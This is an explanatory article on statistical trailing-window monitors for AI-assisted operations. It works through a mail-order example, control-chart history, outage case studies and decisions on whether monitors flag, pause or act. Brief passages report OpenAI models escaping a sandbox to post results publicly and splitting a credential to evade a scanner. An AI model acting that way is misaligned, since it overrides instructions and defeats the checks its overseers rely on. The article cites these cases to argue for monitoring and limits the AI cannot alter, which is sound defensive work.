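# Flagging statistically unusual days in AI-assisted operations: monitors that compare each day with a trailing window and leave action to people

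## What a trailing-window monitor does

A trailing-window monitor is a small program that compares each day's figure for some activity with the figures from the days just before it, and notifies a person when the new figure is unusually far from them. A physicist at a telephone manufacturer drew the first version on paper in 1924, and health departments later adapted it to watch for outbreaks of disease. The method suits any work that produces daily figures, including AI-assisted operations, meaning recurring work in which AI systems carry out some steps and people remain responsible for the result.

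AI-assisted operations need monitoring after the AI system goes into service, because tests before release take place in controlled settings and the system may respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) call this monitoring crucial in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and find that its methods and even its vocabulary are still developing. They divide it into six kinds, and a daily count helps mainly with two of them, checking whether the system still works as intended and whether its service is steady.

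The running example here is an invented mail-order company whose AI system answers about 400 customer requests a day. The system looks up orders, issues small refunds and passes whatever it cannot settle to staff. Staff are responsible for everything it sends out, but nobody reads all 400 replies. Every midnight, a program records how many requests the system answered that day. A quantity recorded once a day in this way is called a series. The company could also keep other series, such as the money it refunded or the number of tool calls, which are requests the AI system sends to other software, for instance to trace a parcel.

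### One score, worked by hand

One Monday, the system answers 431 requests. To judge whether that is high, the monitor compares it with the trailing window, a fixed number of the most recent past days that moves forward by one day each day. In this example, the window is seven days long, and customers write at about the same rate on weekends as on weekdays. The seven daily request counts form the reference distribution, the spread of values that the monitor treats as normal.

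| Day | Requests | Distance from the mean (400) | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 392 | −8 | 64 |
| Tuesday | 406 | 6 | 36 |
| Wednesday | 388 | −12 | 144 |
| Thursday | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 416 | 16 | 256 |
| Saturday | 392 | −8 | 64 |
| Sunday | 406 | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 2,800 | 0 | 600 |

The mean is the total divided by the number of days, or 2,800 / 7 = 400. The standard deviation measures how far the daily values typically are from that mean. The program adds up the squared distances from the mean (600), divides by one less than the number of days (600 / 6 = 100) and takes the square root, which is 10. It divides by six rather than seven because the mean is calculated from the same seven values and so is a little closer to them than the true long-run average would be.

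The score is the day's distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

score = (day's value − mean) / standard deviation = (431 − 400) / 10 = 3.1

A day with 385 requests would score −1.5. The company must also choose a threshold, the score beyond which the monitor flags a day. If the threshold is 3 in either direction, a staff member finds a notice on Tuesday morning that Monday was statistically unusual. After the flag, the AI system keeps answering requests as before until a person decides otherwise.

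The same arithmetic applies to data other than customer requests. Third Bit's *Anomaly Detection in Patient Vital Signs*, a programming lesson, uses it on heart rates. In one exercise, recent readings of 68, 70 and 72 have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2, so a new reading of 74 scores 2. The lesson also explains that a lower threshold catches more real changes but flags more ordinary variation.

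### Ordinary variation and findable causes

The need for a rule, rather than a person's reading of a chart, arose in manufacturing. Around 1920 Western Electric, which made telephones for the Bell System, learned that workers who adjusted a process after every departure from its average could make the product more variable. Some departures, however, did require repair. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), the company asked Walter Shewhart, a physicist on its staff, to find a way to tell the two apart. In 1924 he produced the control chart, a graph of measurements in time order with a line at the average and a limit on either side. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints the memo that came with it, in which Shewhart sought a form of inspection report that would "give at a glance the greatest amount of accurate information".

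Shewhart's *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) explains the reasoning behind the chart, starting with handwriting. If a person writes the letter *a* several times and tries to make the copies identical, they will still differ because of rough paper, uneven pencil lead and other influences that nobody could fully list. Yet the copies stay within a certain range, and a reader can tell one person's from another's. Shewhart called the unknown influences behind such variation chance causes, and he called the causes that an engineer can find and remove assignable causes. A process affected only by chance causes still varies, but within limits that can be learned from past experience.

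Two of his own series show why it is hard to judge by eye whether a month is unusual. In May inspectors found 15 defective pieces among 498 of one kind of apparatus, or 3.0 per cent. In February they found 3 among 99 of another kind, also 3.0 per cent. Both products averaged about 1 per cent over the year. The two months look equally bad on a plain graph, but only the May figure fell outside the limits for its product. The February limits were wider because far fewer pieces were inspected, and with only a hundred or so in a month, one or two extra defects change the percentage a lot.

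Shewhart thought that only results could justify such limits, not statistical theory, so he reported results. The Bell companies followed about thirty mass-produced telephone items and looked for a cause whenever a monthly figure fell outside its limits. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the share of items in control, in his sense, rose from 68 to 84 per cent, while the average share of defective pieces fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent. There was no comparison group, and a factory may improve for other reasons in three years. Still, these results are fair evidence that it is worth looking for a cause when a point falls outside the limits.

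Shewhart observed that unless the limits are wide enough to include every possible value, even a perfectly steady process will sometimes produce a value outside them. A flag on a day with only ordinary variation is a false alarm, and every monitor of this kind raises some. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Shewhart settled on limits three standard deviations from the average because in practice they had roughly balanced the cost of useless searches against the cost of missed trouble.

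The trailing window came into wide use through public health. Before 2001, most statistical methods for spotting outbreaks needed at least five years of past data (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, 2005). After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax mailings that soon followed in the US, health officials wanted a method they could use immediately. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a candidate in its Early Aberration Reporting System, which began as a watch for bioterrorism at large public events and came to be used routinely on emergency-room visits, 911 calls, school absences and sales of over-the-counter medicines (CDC, *Early Aberration Reporting System*, 2006). Its simplest rules take the mean and standard deviation of one recent week and flag a day whose count is more than three standard deviations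 above that mean.

*Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) classes these rules as Shewhart charts with a moving average. Their distinguishing feature is that the reference period moves forward every day. A week of data is enough to begin with, and a January day is compared only with other winter days. The mail-order company is in much the same position as those health officials. Its AI system is too new to have five years of records, and the next version of the model may make the old records useless.

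### A monitor in use

The database company Neo4j publishes a working example called *Anomaly Watch*, which tracks traffic to the company's website, including the number of sessions, or visits. Each day it compares yesterday's value with the mean and standard deviation of the previous 14 days and grades the score by size, whether the value is unusually high or low. A score of 2.0 or more is labeled a "notice", 2.5 a "warning" and 3.5 "critical". The mail-order company's 431 requests, with a score of 3.1, would have counted as a warning.

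A 14-day window contains both weekdays and weekends, and Neo4j says it chose two weeks so that the comparison would adapt to their different traffic. The adaptation is only partial, because the window pools the two kinds of day. If a site has 1,000 sessions every weekday and 600 every Saturday and Sunday, the two-week mean is about 886 and the standard deviation about 188. A Tuesday on which traffic falls to 600 then scores −1.5, which does not reach even the lowest grade, because the quiet weekends have widened the spread.

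Neo4j acknowledges other blind spots. The window absorbs trends that build over several weeks "by design". A fault that lasts an hour may not show in the daily total. Visits from one source can stop while total sessions hold steady, and the monitor won't flag this unless someone has added that source to the list of series. Neo4j recommends the monitor as a safety net, especially in the week of a launch or redesign, and that level of reliance seems about right.

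### Flagged and unflagged days

A flag means that the day's value is rare relative to recent days, so the same value can be flagged one day and not the next. If the mail-order company answers 431 requests again on Tuesday, the window no longer includes the old Monday, with 392, but does include the new one, with 431. The mean is now 405.6 and the standard deviation 14.6, so the second 431 scores only 1.7 and isn't flagged.

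A flag means that a day is unusual, not that something is wrong. Neo4j's grades rank distance from the mean, so a website can reach "critical" because an article suddenly finds a large audience, which is good news. The 431 requests might come from a delayed shipment, a successful sale, a logging error that counts some requests twice, or an AI system that closes cases too early, so that customers have to write again. The score is 3.1 in all four cases, so somebody has to read some of the requests to find out the cause.

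Health agencies let people decide how to respond to alarms, which Noufaily and colleagues describe as a first indication. Public Health England's systems checked more than 12,000 series a day, and staff assessed the risk behind the alarms before acting on only a minority of them.

The opposite mistake, assuming that nothing went wrong on an unflagged day, is easier to make because nothing prompts anyone to check. Suppose an update leaves the mail-order company's AI system quoting the wrong refund period to every customer who asks. Customers keep writing and the system keeps answering, so the day ends with 402 requests and a score of 0.2. The fault doesn't appear in this series. It might appear in a different one, but only if the company was already recording it.

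Ordinary variation can hide a disturbance even when it does enter the series. Hutwagner and colleagues added artificial outbreaks to simulated daily counts and tested the CDC's methods on them. The simplest seven-day rule flagged at least one day in 60 per cent of the outbreaks and missed the rest. As a group, the methods did worst on outbreaks that lasted a single day.

*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case at Anthropic, where three changes made between March 4 and April 16, 2026, worsened the company's programming assistant. One of them contained a bug that made the assistant discard its earlier reasoning at every turn once a session had sat idle for an hour. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. Users complained from early March, but at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback,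 and neither the staff's own use of the product nor the company's tests reproduced the faults. Anthropic had the same difficulty the summer before with three infrastructure bugs, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes. Both accounts concern complaints rather than daily scores, but a daily score would have had the same problem because it averages a partial fault with all the unaffected traffic.

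Shewhart had noticed the asymmetry. His thirty telephone items showed that engineers can find causes when points fall outside the limits, but not that there is nothing to find when points fall inside. For that he turned to other cases, including a new insulating material. When 204 measurements of its electrical resistance were averaged in fours, several averages fell outside the limits. Researchers found and removed several causes, after which a fresh series stayed entirely inside the limits and considerable further work found nothing more. The absence of outlying points was informative in that case because people had already searched the process thoroughly and removed the causes they found. A company that switched on its monitor last week has done no such search, so an unflagged day shows only that the number of requests was similar to the numbers on the previous seven days, which may have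 had problems too.

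## Deciding what the monitor may do: flag, pause or act

When the mail-order company's monitor scored Monday at 3.1, it sent a notice and left the AI system running. The company could instead have allowed the monitor to pause the system until somebody had read the replies, or to change a setting to bring the next day's figure back to normal. The company has to decide in advance what the monitor may do, because nobody will be at work at midnight to make the decision.

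### Four functions, automated separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the work of people and machines into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. An organisation can automate each to a different degree. A flag-only monitor automates the first two almost completely, since it counts the requests, calculates the score and compares it with the threshold. Staff choose the response and carry it out. People also set the threshold beforehand, and it determines only whether somebody gets a notice.

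Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do and doesn't merely replace them. This applies even to a monitor that takes no action itself. Staff who used to skim a few replies each morning may stop once a program flags unusual days for them.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes intermediate arrangements by adapting the levels that engineers use to classify self-driving vehicles. At level 0 the system triggers no action, so a flag-only monitor belongs there. At level 2 it recommends actions from a fixed list and a person decides. If the company's notice said "suggested action: send refunds to staff for approval", the monitor would have moved from level 0 to level 2. At level 3 the system carries out actions of low or moderate importance by itself and hands over anything outside its domain. The organisation then needs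 enough capacity to deal with everything handed over, a requirement that is easy to overlook. At level 4 the system also takes important actions, provided they are reversible.

### Correcting a steady process makes it worse

The statistical argument against automatic correction comes from a demonstration that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming made famous. As the Deming Institute describes it, an operator drops marbles through a funnel onto a sheet of paper marked with a target. The marbles scatter around the target even when the funnel points straight at it. The operator can leave the funnel alone or move it after each drop to compensate for the last error. For example, if a marble lands 3 units to the left, the operator moves the funnel 3 units to the right.

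Compensating sounds sensible and doubles the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To see why, put the target at 0 and call the chance errors of successive drops e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on. They are independent of each other and share a variance σ². The first marble lands at e₁, so the operator moves the funnel to −e₁. The second lands at e₂ − e₁. The operator now moves the funnel by the opposite of that amount, from −e₁ to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. From the second drop onwards each result is the difference between two chance errors, and its average square is

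average of (e₂ − e₁)² = average of e₂² + average of e₁² − 2 × average of e₁e₂ = σ² + σ² − 0 = 2σ²

The last term is zero because independent errors with a mean of zero are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. The standard deviation therefore rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. Each correction tries to cancel an error that was not going to recur, so it adds the reverse of that error to the next drop.

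University of Alberta's *The Funnel Experiment* reproduces 15 drops from one of Deming's books. Six of them show the mechanism:

| Drop | Result, funnel left alone | Funnel position after correction | Result with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| 6 | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The squared errors over all 15 drops total 114 with the funnel left alone and 310 with correction. The ratio is 2.7 rather than 2 because, by chance, errors of opposite sign often followed one another in this short run. If the operator instead aims each drop at the spot where the last marble landed, the marbles wander away from the original target without limit. According to Pyzdek's *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, ordinary correction is harder to notice because the output is still stable, only more variable. He finds it in automated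 equipment that measures the last part and adjusts for the next.

The mail-order company could build the same thing by accident. Suppose its AI system passes about 40 requests a day to staff, with a standard deviation of 6, and a setting controls how readily it does so. Each midnight a program adjusts the setting to offset that day's difference from 40. On Monday, 49 requests reach staff by chance, so the program lowers the setting by enough to cut 9 requests a day. Tuesday would have brought 36 requests without the correction but now brings 27, and some customers who need a person don't reach one.

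The correction also makes the monitor less sensitive. Once the trailing window has filled with corrected days, the standard deviation is about 8.5 instead of 6, and a real jump of 20 requests scores 2.4 instead of 3.3. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007) show in *The Funnel Experiment* that correction also makes each result depend on earlier ones, while ordinary control charts assume independence. They simulated a funnel that moved by the average of the last two errors. Charts meant to allow for dependence, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, flagged between 40 and 68 per cent of the groups of readings from the unchanged process. Two other common kinds of chart flagged nothing, even after the process had changed. The test was hard, because the simulation reduced every result to one of three values and the change in the process didn't change the mean. Still, a company that corrects a series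 automatically can't assume its old threshold means the same thing.

The program could correct only on flagged days. Singer and Ben-Gal trace a proposal of this kind to Box and Kramer. It avoids most needless corrections, but those that remain are large. If 59 requests go to staff by chance alone, the score is 3.2 and the program turns the setting down by 19. The next day's count then centres on 21. Because the limits are still 22 and 58, that day is more likely than not to raise another flag, this time caused by the correction.

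The funnel argument, however, holds only for a steady process. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that such processes are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where automatic control had worked very well for decades. If the daily count shifts by an amount d and stays there, leaving it alone gives an average squared error of σ² + d², whereas full correction gives 2σ² once it has taken effect. Full correction therefore gives the smaller error whenever the lasting shift exceeds one standard deviation, which is 6 requests in the example. A program can also correct only a fraction g of each error, which multiplies the variance of a steady process by 2/(2 − g). With g at one fifth, the variance rises by only 11 per cent, and the program still removes about nine tenths of a lasting shift within ten days.

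So Deming's demonstration rules out reacting in full to single results without knowing whether the process has moved, which a flag doesn't establish. It does not rule out automatic control, but such control also needs a known link between the setting and the figure. The company has no setting for how many customers write in. It can adjust the number of handovers, but doing so can conceal the trouble. If an update has broken order lookup, the AI system is right to pass more requests to staff, and a program that pushes the count back to 40 leaves those customers with a system that can't find their orders. In a passage that the University of Alberta quotes, Deming called this tampering, meaning action on the system without action on the cause of the trouble.

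### Automatic responses to misleading signals

Stopping or replacing a faulty component requires no fine adjustment, so the funnel is less relevant. The risk is that the signal is wrong or that the response makes the signal worse, as two large outages illustrate.

In September 2010, an automatic correction system overloaded Facebook's databases and led to an outage of about two and a half hours for many users (Facebook, 2010). The system looked for invalid configuration values in a cache, a fast temporary store, and replaced them from the permanent copy. This worked when only the cache was wrong. That day, staff changed a permanent copy to a value that the checking software treated as invalid. Every client that saw it tried to repair it by querying the same group of databases, which soon faced hundreds of thousands of queries a second. When a query failed, the client treated the error as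 another invalid value and deleted the cached entry, which led to more queries. The loop continued even after engineers had fixed the original value, and they had to turn the site off to break it. Afterwards they disabled the correction system.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the October 2025 failure at Amazon's cloud business to a timing fault in the software that maintains internet addresses for a database service. Health checks caused trouble hours later, in a service that spreads connections across many servers, tests them regularly and removes any that fail. New servers had come into use before their network settings reached them, so some checks failed although the equipment was sound. The service repeatedly removed and restored servers as the results alternated between failing and passing. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays triggered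 an automatic failover that took whole groups of servers out of use, leaving some customers without enough capacity for their traffic.

AWS detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy servers back and ended customers' connection errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 PM.

Both cases involved signals more direct than a score of 3.1. A failed health check means that a server did not answer properly, while a statistical flag means only that a day was unusual compared with the week before. If the more direct signal can mislead, a monitor should be allowed to do less in response to a statistical flag. In each case, the response also strengthened the signal that triggered it, and the same could easily happen on a small scale at the mail-order company. If its monitor shut the AI system down whenever requests ran high, customers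 who got no reply would write again and push the count higher.

These cases overrepresent failures, though, because companies publish long accounts of automation that failed and hardly ever of a failover that worked. AWS kept its failover and plans to limit how much capacity one load balancer, the component that distributes connections, can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. The right lesson seems to be that automatic action can be worth having if there is a cap on how much it can do before a person looks.

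### When a notice comes too late

Some harm happens before anyone can read a notice. In late July 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital made a mistake when installing new code in its order-routing software. According to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator, the router then failed to register when certain orders had been filled, and in the first 45 minutes of trading on August 1 it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for every minute of the fault. A monitor that totals the day's orders at midnight would have given that day an enormous score, but too late to help.

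Earlier warning didn't help Knight either. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error, but the firm did not act on them that day. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so they are poor evidence of how people respond to real ones. They do show that an emailed warning protects a firm only if someone acts on it. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* adds that the firm relied on people to monitor its financial exposure. One account had a position limit, but no automatic control linked that limit to the flow of orders, and the trades exceeded it.

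AI systems can also do things within an hour that nobody can reverse. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which a model was told to post its results only to the company's Slack workspace. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to a public page on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outside participants in the same contest had already seen the method, and they used it in their own entries.

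At the mail-order company, a fault that sends a $15 refund every ten seconds would pay out $5,400 an hour. The company would lose $135,000 if the fault started at 8 a.m. on Monday and no one opened the notice until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and it might lose more if the fault started on a Saturday.

Whether a person or a program should respond is partly a matter of arithmetic. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, compare the two by expected value, using how often each misses a real failure, how often each reacts to a false one, what the mistakes cost and how common failures are. In its simplest form, with p as the share of days on which a fault occurs, the calculation is

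expected daily cost = p × share of faults missed × cost of a missed fault + (1 − p) × share of ordinary days stopped × cost of a needless stop

Suppose that one day in a hundred has a fault and that a needless stop costs the company $300 in late replies and staff time. The other figures are also invented. "Missed" includes faults caught too late to matter.

| | Staff respond to notices | Program stops the system |
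|---|---|---|
| Share of faults missed | 40% | 20% |
| Share of ordinary days stopped needlessly | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected daily cost if a missed fault costs $500 | $2.30 | $3.97 |
| Expected daily cost if a missed fault costs $5,000 | $20.30 | $12.97 |

The program becomes the cheaper choice once a missed fault costs more than about $1,340. People running a new operation won't know its rates this precisely, but they can usually tell a $500 fault from a $50,000 one, and that may be enough to decide.

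### Fixed limits, reversible pauses and defaults

Some harm happens fast enough to justify automatic protection, but a fixed limit provides it better than letting the daily score shut the system down. If refunds on an ordinary day total about $900, the company might have its payment software refuse any refund above $100 and stop all automatic refunds once the day's total reaches $3,000. The refund loop would then run for little more than half an hour and cost at most $3,000.

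A fixed limit, such as $3,000, is based on what the company can afford to lose, while the score is based on recent days. The two need to stay separate because a slow rise eventually looks normal against a trailing window, but the limit stays the same until a person changes it. A fixed limit can also apply to the difference between two quantities. The SEC found that Knight lacked a control comparing the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. There were 4 million leaving and 212 entering, a difference large enough to detect without statistics.

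The limit belongs in software that the AI system cannot alter or get around. In another case that OpenAI reports, a scanner blocked its model from using an access credential, so the model split the credential in two and reassembled it later to avoid detection. Telling the AI system to refund no more than $3,000 a day is therefore weaker protection than having the payment system block any refunds beyond that total. The limit should also stop the activity rather than adjust it. The University of Alberta notes Deming's warning that continually adjusting a process back and forth to keep it within specification can cause severe losses.

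Where no fixed limit fits, a monitor can pause part of the operation. A pause is reversible if work can resume later with nothing lost except time, but a wider pause delays more people. Halting the whole system makes 400 people wait, while most customers notice nothing if the company holds only refunds and the AI system keeps answering questions. Even a narrow pause can leave a task half done, with a refund paid but the order still marked as open, so the software should finish or cancel the current step before it stops.

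A notice also needs a default action in case nobody answers in time. If the request count is unusual, the default can be to carry on. If the refund total is unusual, the company might send automatic refunds to a staff queue unless someone responds within 30 minutes. The deadline has to be shorter than the time in which serious harm can occur, so a daily check is too slow for anything that can go seriously wrong within minutes. The company would therefore need to check the refund total during the day as well. Staff also need written instructions for responding to a notice, which the SEC also found insufficient at Knight.

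### A monitor that pauses and asks

OpenAI has built a monitor that can pause work, a middle option between flagging and acting. In 2026 it let some staff use a model designed to work on one problem for very long periods, and the model repeatedly looked for ways around its restrictions. OpenAI withdrew access and added safeguards, including a monitor that checks a session's actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor checks the whole sequence of actions because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. When it finds such signs, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

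In terms of the four functions, this monitor chooses and carries out one response, the pause, and leaves the next decision to a person. A false alarm only delays one session, so the monitor can be set cautiously. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often. A daily monitor lacks this advantage if its only way to pause is to stop the service for everyone.

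The evidence that the arrangement works is encouraging but limited. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. It does not report the number of catches or false pauses, and it acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. The design also relies on the user, who wants the task finished and may be quick to press "continue". For refunds or customer data, a company might prefer to leave that decision to someone with less stake in the result.

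### Choosing the response for each series

The right permission for a monitor varies from one series to another, even within one company. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance for customers who run AI agents, sorts anomalies by kind. Performance anomalies start an automated investigation, behaviour anomalies go to a person for review, and security anomalies are escalated urgently. An automated investigation is a useful addition to a flag, since a program can collect the day's failed requests and recent updates without changing anything. However, the kind of anomaly is only a rough guide to urgency, because slow replies and uncontrolled refunds might both count as performance problems even though only the refunds can empty an account.

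The choice depends more directly on how fast the harm grows, whether anyone can undo it, how often the signal is wrong and how much a stop costs. The hardest case combines fast, irreversible harm with an unreliable signal and an expensive stop. No monitor setting solves that, so the company should change the work itself, for example by holding payments for a few hours before sending them. The table applies this reasoning to the mail-order company.

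| What the company watches | Speed of harm | Can it undo the harm? | False-alarm rate | Cost of stopping | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual number of requests | Days | Usually | Moderate | High: customers get no replies | Flag only |
| Unusual number of handovers to staff | Hours to days | Mostly, by writing to customers again | Moderate | High | Flag, with the day's cases attached; no automatic adjustment |
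| Unusual share of failed parcel-tracking calls | Hours | Yes | Moderate | Low, if only tracking stops | Flag, then pause tracking if nobody answers by a set time |
| One session with signs of bypassing a restriction | Minutes | Sometimes | Unknown at first | Low: one customer waits | Pause the session; a person decides whether it continues |
| Refund total above $3,000 | Minutes | Rarely | Very low, because ordinary days stay far below | Low: staff approve refunds by hand | Stop automatic refunds at once, by a fixed limit |
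| Large payments with no reliable sign of error | Minutes | No | High | High | Delay every payment or require approval beforehand; do not rely on a monitor |

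## Choosing what to count each day

The number of requests stayed normal when an update left the mail-order company's AI system quoting the wrong refund period, so the company also needs to track other daily figures. To choose them, it has to work out which figures each kind of failure would raise or lower.

| Series | Failures that raise it | Failures that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled | Customers write again because the reply didn't help; the log counts requests twice | The contact form is down; part of the log is missing |
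| Cost | Repeated steps; longer replies; loss of cheap cached text | The system abandons tasks early or reasons less about each one |
| Tool calls | Repeated steps; new attempts after a failure | The system guesses instead of looking up the order |
| Failed or blocked calls | A broken tool; attempts to use tools that the rules forbid | The system no longer tries the tool; the block has stopped working |
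| Refusals | An update made the system too cautious; more people try to misuse it | An update removed a restriction |
| Handovers to staff | Order lookup is broken | The system answers questions it should pass on; the staff queue is broken |
| Corrections by staff | More replies are wrong | Staff have stopped checking |
| Complaints | Wrong or late replies | The complaint form is broken; customers have given up |

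### Repeated work and its cost

The number of tool calls is a good daily count for finding an AI system that is stuck. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied loops, in which an AI agent (a system that works through a task in many steps) repeats a tool call and gets the same result. In their tests, one small model took an average of 10.5 more actions in runs with a loop than in runs without one. Across six models, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of other runs. Hard tasks may cause both the loops and the failures, but a monitor can still be useful as long as the two occur together.

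Suppose the mail-order company's system makes 1,200 tool calls a day, three per request, with a standard deviation of 60. If an update causes loops in 60 of the 400 requests and each loop adds ten calls, the total rises to 1,800, which gives a score of 10. The number of requests doesn't change, and the number of errors may not either, because looping has no failure signal of its own and tends to show up as timeouts, according to *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025).

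A single request can be enough to start a loop with no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops and confirmed 68 in 47 projects. They did not watch the systems run, so their figures don't show how often these loops start in service.

Cost partly measures the same thing as tool calls. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) concludes that most of the spending on its coding tasks depended on the number of turns, the rounds in which a model reads a result and chooses its next step. Cost also varies between runs of the same coding task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. A few difficult tasks can therefore make an ordinary day look expensive, so recording the costs of cheap and expensive kinds of work separately helps.

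Still, cost can reveal faults in quality. The bug that made Anthropic's programming assistant discard its earlier reasoning in spring 2026 also prevented the reuse of cached text, and the company believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. Another change that spring reduced the default amount of reasoning. Users noticed that the assistant seemed less intelligent, but a chart of spending would have shown only a lower cost per request.

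### Failures, handovers and corrections

A broken tool can raise or lower the number of calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) found that one model, when planning one step at a time, repeated an identical call in 30 to 45 per cent of tasks on two tests, often after the call had failed or returned nothing. When a model repeats a failing call, failed calls and total calls rise together. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes models that abandon a task after a passing tool error, which lowers the total. The same models often skipped checks, such as looking at what was already in a shopping cart before paying. Skipping checks also lowers the total, without producing any error.

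Blocked calls need a separate series from failed calls because a blocked call means that the AI system tried something the rules forbid. A failed call usually means that a tool is broken. Ten blocked attempts to open the payroll file are not routine, even though ten failed parcel lookups are.

Corrections are the most direct evidence of wrong replies, but their number also depends on how carefully staff check. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* warns that people skip verification when a wrong answer sounds confident. If corrections fall from five a day to one, the replies may have improved or the staff may have become less careful. It is easier to tell which if staff check a fixed number of randomly chosen replies, say 40 a day, and the company records how many they actually checked.

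Counting complaints doesn't require a reviewer, but they arrive late and only from people who bother to write. The company should file each one under the date of the reply that caused it, or a fault on Monday will appear as a small rise spread over the rest of the week.

### Rates, denominators and small numbers

Tracking the share of requests handed over to staff, rather than the number, prevents both false alarms on busy days and missed problems on quiet ones. If a sale brings in 600 requests instead of 400 and the AI system behaves as before, handovers rise from 40 to 60. The standard deviation is usually 6, so that count scores 3.3 even though the share is still 10 per cent. On a quiet day with 200 requests, 40 handovers would be an ordinary count, but the share would have doubled.

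Hospitals have the same problem because a busy day brings more patients with every kind of illness. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, found that adjusting for total visits improved detection in most of their comparisons. They acknowledge that total visits are not the ideal denominator but consider them better than none. A rate is also practical because a program can calculate it from part of a day's data.

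The choice of denominator affects which days look unusual. Suppose 24 of 1,200 tool calls fail on an ordinary day, or 2 per cent, and then a single request repeats a failing call 500 times. The share of failed calls jumps to 31 per cent, though only one customer is affected. The share of requests with at least one failed call hardly changes, so it is a better guide to how many customers have a problem. Some figures, such as dollars refunded, should remain totals, because a day with twice the requests and twice the refunds still costs the company twice as much.

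With few cases, a rate varies wildly. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to monitoring online services, gives the example of a service with ten requests an hour, where one failure makes an error rate of 10 per cent. If each call fails independently with probability p, the standard deviation of the failure rate among n calls is

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 2 per cent of calls fail on an ordinary day, the standard deviation of the daily failure rate is 0.4 percentage points with 1,200 calls and 3.1 points with 20. The company should therefore set a minimum number of cases for each rate, and the monitor should calculate no score on days that fall below it. For failed calls, the minimum might be 100 calls, which would include about two failures on an ordinary day. The minimum can be lower for more common events.

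It could also pool several small services, but Google points out that this can hide the complete failure of one of them. If a gift-voucher tool receives 5 of the 1,200 calls and all 5 fail, the overall failure rate rises only from 2 to 2.4 per cent. Google also suggests sending artificial requests, but successful tests can hide the errors that real users see. Test traffic also needs a label. *Summary of data reported to CDC's national automated biosurveillance system, 2008* mentions three sudden rises in hospital visits that turned out to be artificial records from preparedness drills.

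### Unusually low values

Health departments look for increases because a fall in illness is rarely an emergency. The CDC rule that Tokars and colleagues set out to improve scores any count at or below the mean as zero. A company that copies such a rule will not be alerted when a figure drops sharply.

For an AI system, a sharp drop in a count can be the clearest sign of trouble. If handovers drop from 40 to 15, the score is −4.2. The new version may be better at solving problems, or it may be answering angry customers it used to pass to a person. If refusals fall to zero after an update, a restriction may have disappeared. Both changes look like good news on a chart, so people are unlikely to investigate them unless they are flagged.

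### Late and missing data

A low value can also mean that the data have not arrived. According to *Pakistan's national COVID-19 response*, some health facilities reported late during the pandemic, so case counts were low at weekends and surged by midweek. The response team smoothed the figures with three-day or weekly averages. A daily monitor would have registered the reporting delays as a quiet weekend followed by an outbreak.

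Missing days also distort later scores once they enter the trailing window. If Thursday's log had been lost in the worked example at the start and the program had recorded a zero, the mean would have fallen from 400 to 343 and the standard deviation would have risen from 10 to 152. The following Monday would then have scored 0.6 instead of 3.1.

The program therefore has to distinguish "no requests" from "no data". *Establishing a nationwide emergency department-based syndromic surveillance system* reports that Taiwan's system shut down for two days in August 2004, before anyone had set up a daily check on incoming data, and again for the first half of March 2005. The health agency then installed a program that emails a hospital's computer staff whenever the hospital's data fail to arrive. The mail-order company can do the same by having each source write a closing record at midnight, even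 if the day's total is zero. If the record is missing, the monitor reports missing data, calculates no score and leaves the day out of the window.

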